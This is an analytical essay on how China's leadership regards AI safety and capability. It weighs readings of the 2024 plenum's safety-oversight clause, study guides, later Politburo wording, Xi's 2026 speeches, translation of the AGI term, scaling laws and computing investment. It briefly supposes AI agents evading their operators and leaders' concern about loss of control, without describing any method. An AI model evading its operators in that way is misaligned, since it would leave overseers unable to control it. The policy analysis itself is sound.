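Good evidence supports the first premise. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned Xi in person about catastrophic risks from AI in Beijing in July 2023. Chinese scientists were making the same argument. Andrew Yao, to whom Xi wrote a letter of praise in June 2024, said the following month that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan had also warned, in a paper they co-wrote in 2023, that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

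But the leaders were also hearing other advice. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a few weeks before the plenum, Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called for a rapid shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen, then the only scientist known to have lectured the Politburo on AI, described AGI as a distant possibility. Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who directs a state-backed AGI programme, argued that developing AI was as important as the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Yin Hejun, the science minister, wrote that development was China's greatest source of security. Xi had heard the warnings, but we do not know which side persuaded him.

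The Economist also reported that Party leaders' study sessions began to cover AI risks and how to control them soon after an international meeting of scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The official list of Politburo study sessions has a gap between February and May of that year. If the magazine meant the Politburo, an unannounced session on AI would fill that gap. However, it gave no date, lecturer or source, and "party leaders" could mean lower-ranking officials.

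The second premise is sound, but it supports a fear of large-scale harm more than a fear of extinction. In the third, The Economist took the call for AI safety oversight to refer to the technology's potential to endanger humans. That reading is plausible given the hazards listed alongside it, but dangers to humans range from faulty medical software to the loss of control that worries Yao, so the premise doesn't give the argument enough support. The fourth premise depends on the study guide.

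Sheehan has been more cautious. Soon after the decision came out, in a social media thread quoted by Bit Wise, he called the clause a "big deal, imho" and "the clearest indication we've seen" that AI safety concerns had reached the top leadership. By late August, after reading the follow-up documents, he still thought the leaders were worried about large-scale threats and planned to act, but he found it unclear which risks they meant or what they would do.

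### The case for ordinary public-safety administration

A more modest interpretation is that the Committee was adding AI to the things the Chinese state already inspects for hazards, such as food, medicines, factories and computer networks. The usual term for this work is 安全监管, "safety supervision". On this view, the drafters reviewed public hazards, noticed that AI had no comparable system and asked for one.

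This accounts well for the verb "establish" and the shared sentence with cybersecurity, without assuming that China's leaders had thought hard about advanced AI. It also fits how some Chinese scholars discussed the clause. Zhang and Li presented the oversight system as a necessary response to AI risks, but also as a first step towards removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth. They wanted "responsible" regulation led by government, with a role for markets and communities. They evidently did not read the clause as an order to slow down, though their emphasis may reflect their institute's specialism in industrial economics.

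Reading the clause as routine administration leaves open which hazards leaders had in mind. An ordinary system for biological safety has to deal with both careless laboratories and deadly epidemics, and a system for AI could likewise cover both small failures and catastrophic ones. Someone who reads the clause this way can therefore still accept that leaders fear severe risks. The two readings conflict only if the severe-risk reading requires leaders to believe that AI could escape human control, and nothing in the clause or those around it requires that.

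### The case for content control

Hutong Research told its clients that Beijing still saw AI governance mainly as a matter of controlling content. It pointed out that the decision mentions generative AI next to news propaganda and online public opinion. It also argued that China's earlier AI rules had grown out of its system for regulating the internet, and that officials tend to reuse methods that have worked. It added that the political danger of unpredictable chatbot output is easier for policymakers to grasp because the Party has long experience of managing public debate.

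That last point bears on how well the leaders understand AI. A career Party official can see why a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen massacre is a problem without knowing how the model works. Understanding how an AI agent might evade its operators takes much more technical knowledge.

Hutong's analysis, though, leaves out an important part of the decision, the safety clause, and discusses only the line on generative AI. The two passages are in different parts of the document, with different verbs and surrounding text. Sheehan is confident that the safety clause does not refer to AI-generated content, because the drafters dealt with that elsewhere. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, mentioned the oversight system but blurred the distinction by presenting it as part of the effort to manage generative AI.

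The content reading is stronger as a prediction of who would carry out the clause. On 12 August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, head of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, discussed what the plenum meant for his field in an interview with Xinhua. According to Concordia AI's AI Safety in China, his plans for AI included stronger domestic models and computing capabilities, guidance for applications, and standards to maintain a safety or security "bottom line". The following month, a standards committee under his agency published a framework of AI risks, which China Media Project linked to the plenum. If the content regulator builds the oversight system, it will probably devote much of its attention to political content, even though the clause was about something else.

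The Economist described a turf war between agencies in which the industry ministry told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. It reported that most security officials considered falling behind America the greater danger. These disagreements had already pushed a planned national AI law off the government's agenda for the year. A week before the plenum ended, the official responsible for drafting that law warned against putting either safety or expediency first. All sides could easily have accepted a short clause that included no definition and named no agency.

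### What the study guides say

The line that attracted the most attention abroad came from a study guide for Party cadres. The Economist quoted the guide in August 2024 as saying that China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The guide also said that AI would determine "the fate of all mankind" and so must always be controllable. It called for regulation to act before harm occurs rather than react to it.

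Two other accounts of the official study materials are fuller and less dramatic. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI agrees in *AI Policy in China* that the writers emphasised looking ahead and minimising risk. She adds that they supported global AI governance and spoke favourably of the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. Sheehan describes an official explainer that discussed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that Western researchers usually mean by AI safety.

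These accounts are compatible, whether they describe one text or several. Someone can write that AI affects the fate of all mankind and then list job losses and privacy as the risks. Similar wording had already appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opens by saying that AI *governance* bears on the fate of all humanity (攸关全人类命运). The study guide was probably repeating an approved formula, so the phrase is weak evidence that it meant extinction.

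The guide's approving reference to the safety summits is more informative. China signed a declaration about risks from frontier AI at the first summit, in Britain in November 2023, so the guide's writers knew of a foreign debate about those risks and thought it worth recommending to cadres. This shows that the people who explain policy were aware of the debate, but not that Politburo members could explain how such a risk would arise.

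The line about growth rejects growth that sacrifices safety, which is narrower than saying that safety should come before growth. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat another Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In his explanation of the decision, Xi also complained that China still relied too heavily on key technologies controlled by others. Leaders who hold all these views would want safer AI and more of it, and the study guide gives no rule for choosing between the two when they conflict.

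#### Who wrote the guide

The Economist wrote that Xi was "said to have personally edited" the guide. Ng says that Xi and other members of the Standing Committee edited the study materials together. Neither names the person who wrote the passage on AI.

Ng's version makes the claim about Xi less remarkable. Xi and three other Standing Committee members had led the group that drafted the decision, and the Party may simply have credited senior leaders as editors of the companion volume. Such a credit means the leadership endorsed the contents, but it is poor evidence that Xi chose the words about AI or even read them closely.

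The Party also published more than one guide. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* was compiled by teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, according to a note with the translation by CSIS's Interpret: China. Each answer quotes a line from the decision, then gives reasons for it and measures to carry it out. The book is official and useful, but it has less authority than one edited by the Standing Committee. The Economist did not give the title of its guide, so the lines it quoted may not come from the *100 Questions*.

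Of these documents, an opinion article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closest to discussing frontier AI. Sheehan reports that it stressed the potential dangers of large models. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. An opinion article has less authority than a study guide, but the newspaper is unlikely to have printed one that contradicted the leadership weeks after a plenum. The article is the best evidence that the clause was at least meant to include large models.

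### How the wording changed after 2024

| Date | Meeting | What it added on AI safety or governance | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | Establish safety oversight | Public safety, under national security |
| 28 February 2025 | Politburo study session | AI safety as part of "constructing a safer China" | National security |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session | Technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | AI policy |
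| October 2025 | Fourth Plenum | Stronger governance through laws, policies, application norms and ethics; national security capacity | Digital economy; national security |
| 28 April 2026 | Politburo meeting | Better AI governance | Economic policy |
| 30 July 2026 | Politburo meeting | A better governance system for AI | Economic policy |
| October 2026 | Fifth Plenum | No mention of AI in the communiqué as Xinhua reported it | Party self-governance |

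Xi raised AI safety at the February 2025 session on building a safer China. Concordia AI reported this in *AI Safety in China* under the heading of national security and emergency planning, so AI was still grouped with much the same issues as in the plenum decision.

The April 2025 session on AI produced the most specific wording. In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI ranked Xi's reference to monitoring, warning and emergency response among the most detailed treatments of such mechanisms in any high-level Chinese text up to then, and contrasted it with the vaguer plenum clause. The plenum had already called for monitoring, early warning, and prevention and control of *biological* hazards, and Xi was now asking for nearly the same measures for AI. This supports the public-safety reading, since the leadership seems to have extended a familiar way of managing hazards to a new technology.

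**October 2025 and March 2026.** The Fourth Plenum's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan address AI oversight in two places. The section on the digital economy calls for stronger AI governance (加强人工智能治理) and for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules. That list repeats Xi's remarks from April 2025 almost word for word, but omits his call to move quickly. A separate passage on national security calls for greater capacity in emerging fields, including cyberspace, data, AI, biology, nuclear affairs, space and the deep sea.

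The second passage is weak evidence of growing alarm about AI. It lists AI with nuclear and biological matters, but also with the polar regions and low-altitude airspace, where the concern can hardly be mass death. These are all areas of new technology or international competition in which the state wants to be stronger. Here *anquan* is part of the term for national security (国家安全), so the passage is less ambiguous than the 2024 clause but has less to do with accidents. These recommendations were the Central Committee's instructions for the Five-Year Plan that the National People's Congress approved in March 2026.

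The Politburo asked for better AI governance at its economic meetings on 28 April and 30 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026), the July meeting called for improving the AI governance system in the same sentence as building infrastructure networks, supporting basic research, carrying out the AI Plus policy and fostering the "smart economy". At the end of the readout, the Politburo told officials to find hidden dangers and prevent major accidents, but it did not mention AI there.

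Since 2024 the verb has changed from "establish" to "improve", and the object has changed from "safety oversight" to "governance", which is broader and can include ethics, data, content and rules for business. The new wording therefore does not show that the leaders consider the system promised in 2024 complete, though "improve" might suggest that they think a system is in place. The phrase appears among economic policies, but the meeting was about the economy, so its position does not show that safety has lost importance.

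The wording of these texts became more specific once, in April 2025, and more general afterwards. None of the passages names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or sets a point at which a developer would have to stop. The leaders may have left such details to ministries, as they usually do.

The Fifth Plenum, held from 26 to 29 October 2026, was about Party self-governance and adds little on AI. The guiding principles that Xinhua listed from the communiqué concern the Party's political strength, discipline and internal rules. The communiqué does not mention AI, but given the plenum's agenda, this is not evidence that the leaders had lost interest in AI.

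## What the leaders say AI can do

China's leaders mostly describe AI as a technology that will change the economy as electricity did, and they tell officials to use it. They rarely describe it as something that might do most of the intellectual work people do now. A sentence from the Politburo in April 2023 may be an exception, depending on the translation. Xi's speech of July 2026, in which he asked how people should get along with machines that think, may be another.

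### Three pictures of AI

A **general-purpose technology** spreads through almost every industry and changes how people live, as steam power did. The gains may take decades because firms have to reorganise their work around it. A government that sees AI this way will care most about getting it widely adopted.

A **tool for industry** does particular jobs, such as spotting faulty parts on a production line. Officials can treat it much like machine tools or software.

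An **agent that could match or exceed people** chooses its own steps towards a goal and might eventually do the work of a scientist. The comparison with electricity fails here because an AI system good enough at AI research, unlike an electric motor, could help to build its successor. Progress might then speed up sharply, and people might find the results hard to control.

These views of AI overlap. An executive who expects AGI within five years may still compare AI to electricity in a speech, so the comparison alone is weak evidence of what he believes. The effects he expects from AI, and what he tells people to do about it, are more useful evidence.

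The early Chinese texts fit the first two pictures. When the government wrote its 2017 plan, leaders thought of AI mainly in terms of particular uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They also recognised that it could matter in many sectors. Xi expressed this second idea at the 2018 study session when he called AI a "lead goose", meaning that it would pull other industries along. The Third Plenum decision of 2024 lists AI among several strategic industries, and the 2025 study session was about applications and the chips and software they depend on. None of these texts describes AI as a machine that could replace the people using it.

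### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo held a regular meeting on the economy. The readout included one sentence on AI:

> 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

In a readout, the Politburo called on officials to take the development of general artificial intelligence (通用人工智能) seriously, create good conditions for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted the technology. The 2017 plan and the documents that followed had rarely mentioned it.

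Translators disagree about the term. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" and reported that the leaders had publicly expressed concern about it. Heide used "general artificial intelligence" and noted that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is sometimes the right translation. If the Politburo meant AGI, it was asking officials to prepare for machines as capable as people, but if it meant general-purpose AI, it may only have been responding to ChatGPT.

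There is a reasonable case for translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI". It is the usual Chinese name for AGI, and some Chinese readers understood the Politburo's sentence that way at once. In a note to clients that same day, the brokerage Zheshang Securities put the English letters "AGI" beside the term and explained it as machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work. The state-run Economic Daily quoted the sentence and, in Heide's translation, defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which seems to describe more than a chatbot. Within weeks the Beijing city government had published plans that included research on reasoning, agent-like behaviour, alternative routes to general AI, and "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐).

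The first reason to read the term as "general-purpose AI" is that the Politburo used it while discussing growth, next to a call for better conditions for innovation. The city of Beijing then planned mostly to help companies build large models of the kind that already existed, above all with computing power and training data. The Economic Daily's definition does not require a system to match people at anything. Even Zheshang Securities, which read the term as AGI, wanted it for practical reasons. It argued that firms linking separate devices and producers along a supply chain would need AI that could do more than one job, and it recommended seven fields to investors, including smart cars, household appliances and care for the elderly.

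"General-purpose AI" is probably closer to what the Politburo meant. Until then, Chinese policy had dealt largely with systems built for one purpose, and 通用 ("general-use") was the natural word for a system that could do many things. Heide saw the new policies as a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. That seems right, but leaders could back the same kind of research without sharing those companies' belief about where it leads.

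The term's absence from later texts supports this reading. 通用人工智能 (AGI) does not appear in the readout of the 2025 study session, in the published texts of two speeches that Xi gave in January 2026, or in his Shanghai speech that July. The Third Plenum decision used "generative AI" instead. If the Politburo had committed itself to AGI in 2023, the term would probably appear in at least some of these texts, because Party drafters repeat a phrase when the leadership has adopted it as a goal. But the texts don't rule out that the leaders kept the goal and dropped the word, perhaps because an open race for AGI would give Washington another reason to restrict China's access to chips.

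### Xi's two speeches of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. English-language accounts made the speech sound dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), relying on the South China Morning Post, reported that he had called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, described a speech to officials in late January in which Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Telecomlive's version of the same article included Xi's warning that AI must not "spiral out of control", and credited state media.

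The fullest official text, published on 30 April in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, is much calmer and names AI in only one passage. Xi tells officials to watch for new changes in the key factors that affect China's situation, and he gives two examples. The first is a technological revolution "represented by AI" that he says is creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working. He says it has helped development in many respects but has also brought "some latent hazards" (一些潜在隐患), so officials must get better at both using the opportunities and avoiding the risks. The second is China's shrinking and ageing population.

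This version does not include "epoch-making", the steam engine or the warning about control. The newspapers probably did not invent them, because the two English versions of "epoch-making" look like translations of the same Chinese phrase, and another line that Tom's Hardware quotes, against rushing recklessly into new industries, matches the Qiushi text. Qiushi's editors may have cut the stronger remarks, or reporters may have combined the speech with something Xi said elsewhere. The warning about control, for example, resembles a line from a speech he gave ten days later. Xi certainly allowed the Qiushi passage to appear under his name, but "epoch-making" remains a reported remark until someone finds the Chinese original.

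Xi gave the later speech to the Politburo itself, at the study session of 30 January on future industries, and Qiushi published the text some months afterwards. He discusses AI mainly as embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), one of six fields that the Party wants to turn into new sources of growth. The others are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. Xi asks for monitoring, warning and emergency response for new kinds of risk, including "technology out of control" (技术失控), but he is talking about future industries in general.

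Xi ends by warning that if the leaders do not follow changes in technology, they will be like the blind men in the fable who each touch one part of an elephant. He wants leading officials at every level to study the frontier of science and to understand technology and industry. This shows that he considers ignorance of technology a problem among officials, but it does not show how well he thinks his colleagues understand AI.

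### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi's keynote to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 is the longest official text in which he discusses only AI. He began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where American researchers introduced the term "artificial intelligence". He then said that the steam engine had opened the industrial age, electricity had lit up modern society and the internet had connected the world, and that each had changed how people work and live. Newspapers had reported this comparison in January, and it now appears in an official text. It fits the first picture, of AI as a general-purpose technology.

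The next paragraph moves towards the third. Xi said that humanity had to face four questions:

- When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can *anquan* be ensured?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide between rich and poor countries in AI keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

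The official English translation shortens the first question to "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese (当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处) means "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" People normally use the verb 相处 ("get along") for colleagues, neighbours or countries rather than machines. But the line is one of four parallel rhetorical questions in a speech to a foreign audience, and Xi did not say what he meant by thinking or whether he believed any machine could do it yet.

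He then made four proposals:

1. **Openness and innovation.** Countries should encourage open-source AI and spread it through old and new industries. AI is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and Xi called this a rare historic opportunity.
2. **Awareness of risk.** AI should be "secure and controllable".
3. **Respect for different civilisations.** AI should not wear away the world's cultural diversity, and "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI.
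4. **Global governance.** Countries should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations, and help poorer countries build up their own abilities.

Xi opened the paragraph on risk by saying that AI should become a "trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具). A tool is the opposite of the thinking companion in his first question. "Should become" (应当成为) also expresses a hope, which leaves open the possibility of AI that is not a tool or does not deserve trust. He then asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. They should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI under human control at all times. He ended the paragraph by complaining about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a reference to American restrictions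 on technology. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) led with that complaint and the call for a global effort, so many readers abroad encountered the speech mainly as a message to Washington.

Xi mentioned the values of AI while discussing cultures and mutual understanding, so he was probably thinking of what AI systems tell people about history, religion or politics. He may not have meant a system with aims of its own. The line could still interest safety researchers, because AI, unlike a steam engine, has values to shape.

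Much of the rest of the speech is about what China has done and will do, and Xi's examples all involve using AI as a tool. He said that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were worth more than a trillion yuan. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries.

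Near the end of the speech, Xi returned to the dangers of AI, saying in the official English version that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese links these two points more closely, using a "the more … the more" construction to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly the measures against loss of control must improve. Xi therefore treats the danger as growing as the technology advances. This is the closest the speech comes to a claim about what more capable AI would bring.

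### The texts beside the technology

| Date | What AI systems could do | Source | What Xi's remarks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Recognise faces and speech; automate tasks in industry | Carnegie Endowment | Deep learning, cooperation between people and machines, autonomous operation |
| April 2025 | Generate text, reason through problems in steps, act as agents | Toner, in DigiChina's forum | None of these; AI as a "strategic technology" |
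| July 2026 | At least all of the above, after rapid further progress | Xi, on the speed of progress | "Thinking machines"; algorithms that take part in decisions; AI moving into the physical world |

The 2026 speech covers what AI might become more fully than the earlier remarks do, but in philosophical rather than engineering terms. Neither the speech nor the earlier remarks mention that the most important systems of 2025 and 2026 were trained largely on text, or that one system could write both an essay and a computer program.

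Several subjects are missing from the Shanghai speech and from both January speeches:

- **Autonomous agents.** None of the three mentions AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Algorithms that "take part in decisions" and robots are the nearest they come.
- **AI that does AI research.** In April 2025 Xi wanted AI to change how scientists work, and in January 2026 he called for breakthroughs in future industries. He did not discuss what might happen if AI sped up its own development.
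- **AGI and superintelligence.** Neither term appears, and Xi gives no date by which he expects machines to match people.
- **Lost jobs.** Xi says that AI is creating new ways of working, but not that it might leave people without work.

Xi also doesn't mention large models, the technology behind the current boom, in these three speeches, but he does elsewhere. In his New Year's Eve address for 2026, he pointed to breakthroughs in large models and in the domestic chips that power them, according to MLex's *Xi highlights AI, domestic chips as China maps next phase of growth* (2026).

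### Limited grasp or ordinary convention?

The argument that the leaders have a limited grasp of AI starts with Xi's speech to the Politburo on 30 January about the technologies of the future. He treated AI mostly as one growth industry among six. He didn't say that it might transform the other five, though someone who expected AI to match human scientists within a few years would have had good reason to, since AI that good at research could help to design a fusion reactor or a quantum computer. The published version runs to several pages, so the omissions can't be put down to a short news summary. Official style also allows technical language, since Xi spoke of deep learning in 2018 and named brain-computer interfaces in this speech.

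The Shanghai speech can support the same view. Xi raised the idea of thinking machines and then offered training places and weather forecasts. Those would be oddly small promises if he believed such machines were close. The remark about loss of control is more serious, but his staff could have taken it from the international debate, and he may not have thought about how it might happen.

Defenders of the other reading can point to what the Party removes from its own texts. The same-day report of the 20 January speech, in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), gives the international situation and "the new round of technological revolution" as examples of key factors. In the Qiushi text, Xi's examples are AI and population. Unless Qiushi's editors rewrote the passage afterwards, the first report replaced "AI" with a vaguer phrase. And if the newspapers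 were right about "epoch-making", Qiushi left out the strongest thing Xi said about AI. If editors made these cuts, they could also have cut a discussion of agents.

Xi's choice of words depends on the audience too. When he addressed the whole nation, he praised large models as a Chinese achievement. In Shanghai he was trying to win over developing countries and present China as a generous partner, and a speech about machines overtaking people would not have helped. Others at the same conference could raise the subject. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University wrote a report for one of its forums on the risks of the "age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代). Xi must also have heard about large models in April 2025, when he visited the Shanghai start-up centre that China Daily (2026) calls the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, because a foundation model is a large model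 that developers can adapt to many tasks.

Convention is a good explanation for why the leaders avoid terms such as "agent", since these go out of date and a general phrase lets a ministry apply an instruction to later technology. It is a weaker explanation for why they don't discuss what very capable AI would do to China, because Xi could have done so without technical terms. On 20 January he told senior officials that AI was changing how people work, that the population was shrinking, and that such factors were "closely connected". The published speech doesn't discuss whether machines might do the work of the workers China is losing, or what would happen to everyone else if they could.

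## What the leaders say about computing power and scaling

How soon AI could replace the workers China is losing depends partly on how much it improves when developers train it with more computing power. American AI companies have spent heavily because they expect large improvements. China's leaders also want more computing power, but they mostly talk about it as something the whole economy needs, and Xi has questioned whether every province should be building it.

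### The scaling claim

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting the next word of a text. They measure its errors with a number called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. When researchers train models of many sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power increases, provided the models also get more parameters and more text. A simple version of the curve is:

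> L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs, so a company can forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it.

The formula implies diminishing returns. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take a million times as much. Scaling is therefore worth the money only if small reductions in loss bring valuable abilities. So far they often have, and larger models have generally been better at programming, translation and reasoning. But the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Forecasting AGI also requires assuming that abilities will keep improving until they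 cover most intellectual work, and that companies can build data centres fast enough to get there soon.

A leader could hold any of three beliefs about computing power:

- It is useful infrastructure. Factories, hospitals and ministries need it to run AI, much as they need electricity.
- More of it steadily improves the best models, so a country with bigger training clusters will tend to have better AI.
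- Enough of it will produce AGI within a few years.

These beliefs call for different policies. Leaders who see computing power as infrastructure will want it cheap and widely available, and will worry when it sits idle. If they also believe more of it steadily improves models, they will want some very large clusters, because the chips in a training run have to work closely together. Leaders who expect AGI within a few years would have reason to put those clusters ahead of almost everything else, and would worry little about idle data centres in the provinces.

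### Xi's speech to scientists in July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Xi addressed about 4,300 people at a joint meeting for the national science awards, the academies of sciences and engineering, and the national association of scientists. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text the next day. Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that follows the Party's main newspaper, published most of it in English in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*.

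Xi described AI in a single sentence. He said its "key elements" (关键要素) are data, computing power (算力) and algorithms, and that it is founded on new theory in neuroscience, cognitive science, computational science and mathematics, and on work that combines such disciplines. He then listed its characteristics, including cooperation between people and machines.

Calling computing power a key element of AI means only that AI needs it. Xi didn't say that more computing power makes AI better, which is the scaling claim.

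Xi's remarks on theory are harder to reconcile with a strong belief in scaling. People who expect more computing power to produce AGI soon usually think that known methods, perhaps with some improvements, will keep working at a larger scale. Xi instead said that AI rests on theoretical breakthroughs, and he listed neuroscience first. That is closer to the view that important ideas are still missing.

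The list is limited evidence, though. Xi was speaking to leading scientists from every discipline, and he may have mentioned several of their fields out of tact. The sentence also resembles one from the 2018 study session, when he credited AI's progress to big data, supercomputing and brain science, among other things. His drafters may have kept the reference to the brain because it was in those earlier remarks. The newer part is the grouping of data, computing power and algorithms, a standard summary of what AI requires.

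In the rest of the speech, Xi gave computing power no special role. He grouped AI with quantum technology and the life sciences as frontier fields, and put chips in a separate group with advanced manufacturing. Among the resources that research depends on, he named instruments, scientific data and journals. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, but he did not connect this with larger training runs. According to Tracking People's Daily, Cai Qi, another member of the Standing Committee, similarly separated AI from supercomputing at the scientists' congress, where he listed supercomputing with space technology and biotechnology.

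The speech therefore fits both the belief that computing power is useful infrastructure and the belief that more of it steadily improves models. But a leader who expected AGI within a few years would probably have told the country's best scientists something more urgent.

Xi's other remarks on AI do not change this picture. At the 2025 study session he called for coordinated building of computing infrastructure. But he did not include computing power when he named four Chinese strengths, which Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* lists as data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. He may have left it out because export controls had made it a weakness. Xi did not mention computing power or chips in his Shanghai keynote nine days after the science speech, though he had little reason to discuss a shortage in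 front of foreigners.

### The AI Plus policy

The government's most detailed plan for using AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), released on 26 August. It is addressed to every province and ministry and covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

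| Year | Main targets |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Broad and deep integration of AI in the six fields; more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90% adoption; the "intelligent economy" as a major source of growth |
| 2035 | A new stage of development, with an intelligent economy and a smart society |

All of these targets concern the use of AI, not how capable Chinese models should become or how much computing power should go into training them. The term AGI does not appear. The State Council did not specify what the 70% is a percentage of, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the target.

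The 2027 target can sound more competitive in English than it does in Chinese. In CSET's translation, China is to "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six fields. The Chinese word, 率先, means doing something first, and here probably means that these fields should adopt AI before the rest of the economy. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) describes the aim as "significant progress".

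The State Council was more specific than Xi about how AI might affect work. It wanted agents to fill jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, which is one response to the shrinking workforce that Xi discussed in January 2026. It also told officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to direct innovation towards areas likely to create jobs, so the government had considered that AI might displace workers.

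The State Council asked for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and in AI chips. This is the best evidence in the document that officials think bigger training runs matter, because running ordinary applications does not require so many chips in one place. Most of the paragraph on computing power is about infrastructure, however. The government wanted to link data centres, match supply with demand, coordinate computing with electricity and sell computing power as a standard cloud service, so that it would be affordable and "accessible to all".

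The State Council also supported "multi-path" research, new model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. This is weak evidence of how strongly officials believe in scaling. They may want to explore several paths because they aren't certain that larger versions of today's models would lead to AGI, but efficiency and new architectures are also sensible priorities for a country short of advanced chips.

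### Warnings about duplicated and idle investment

Xi made his bluntest remark about computing power at the Central Urban Work Conference, held in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2025 (Xinhua, *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development*, 2025). Two days later the People's Daily reported on its front page that Xi had complained about officials who always propose the same new projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province should be developing industries in these areas. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked the complaint to deflation in China and trade tensions abroad, since factories that make the same products drive down prices and export the surplus.

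Six weeks before the government published AI Plus, Xi grouped computing power with electric cars as an industry that provinces might overbuild. He questioned who should build it, not whether China needs it. His question is consistent with AI Plus if Beijing wants AI used everywhere but not a data centre in every province.

TechRadar, reporting second-hand on Xi's speech to ministers in January 2026, said he had warned provincial governments against reckless spending. It added that earlier spending had left computing power idle in national data centres, and that the authorities had begun to sell the surplus and tighten oversight. TechRadar presents the idle capacity as background, so it isn't clear that Xi mentioned it himself.

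He returned to the theme in his July 2026 speech to scientists, though he did not single out AI. He told regions not to follow trends blindly or chase "hot topics", and criticised inefficient and duplicated spending on science. He also praised the growth in research spending, which rose by an average of 10% a year over the previous five-year plan and reached 2.8% of GDP in 2025. He said this share was above the OECD average for the first time.

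These warnings are only weak evidence that Xi doubts scaling. A leader who wanted the largest possible training run would also dislike small data centres in thirty provinces, because they are no use for training a frontier model. How Xi wants the money and chips used matters more. In his published remarks, he does not tell officials to concentrate these resources in a few giant clusters. AI Plus supports such clusters but mostly proposes to make computing power easier for ordinary users to buy.

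### How much the state is spending

The state distributes some computing power through an open-source AI platform for industry, run by the agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies. By July 2026 the platform had more than 280 partner organisations and offered free use of over 2,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). If the partners shared the chips equally, each would have about seven, which is enough to adapt or run a model but not to train one at the frontier.

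Cities do something similar. Beijing's city government gives companies in one technology park free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times article relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. The article also cites economists' estimate that state-guided investment funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 to 2023. In 2025, China's government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more. Private investment in American AI reached $285 billion in 2025 alone.

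The $184 billion is weaker evidence of a race than its size suggests, because the period it covers began long before ChatGPT and the money went to AI companies in general, which could include makers of face-recognition cameras as well as developers of large models. The promises of 2025 are more relevant to current priorities, but they don't show that the data centres have been built.

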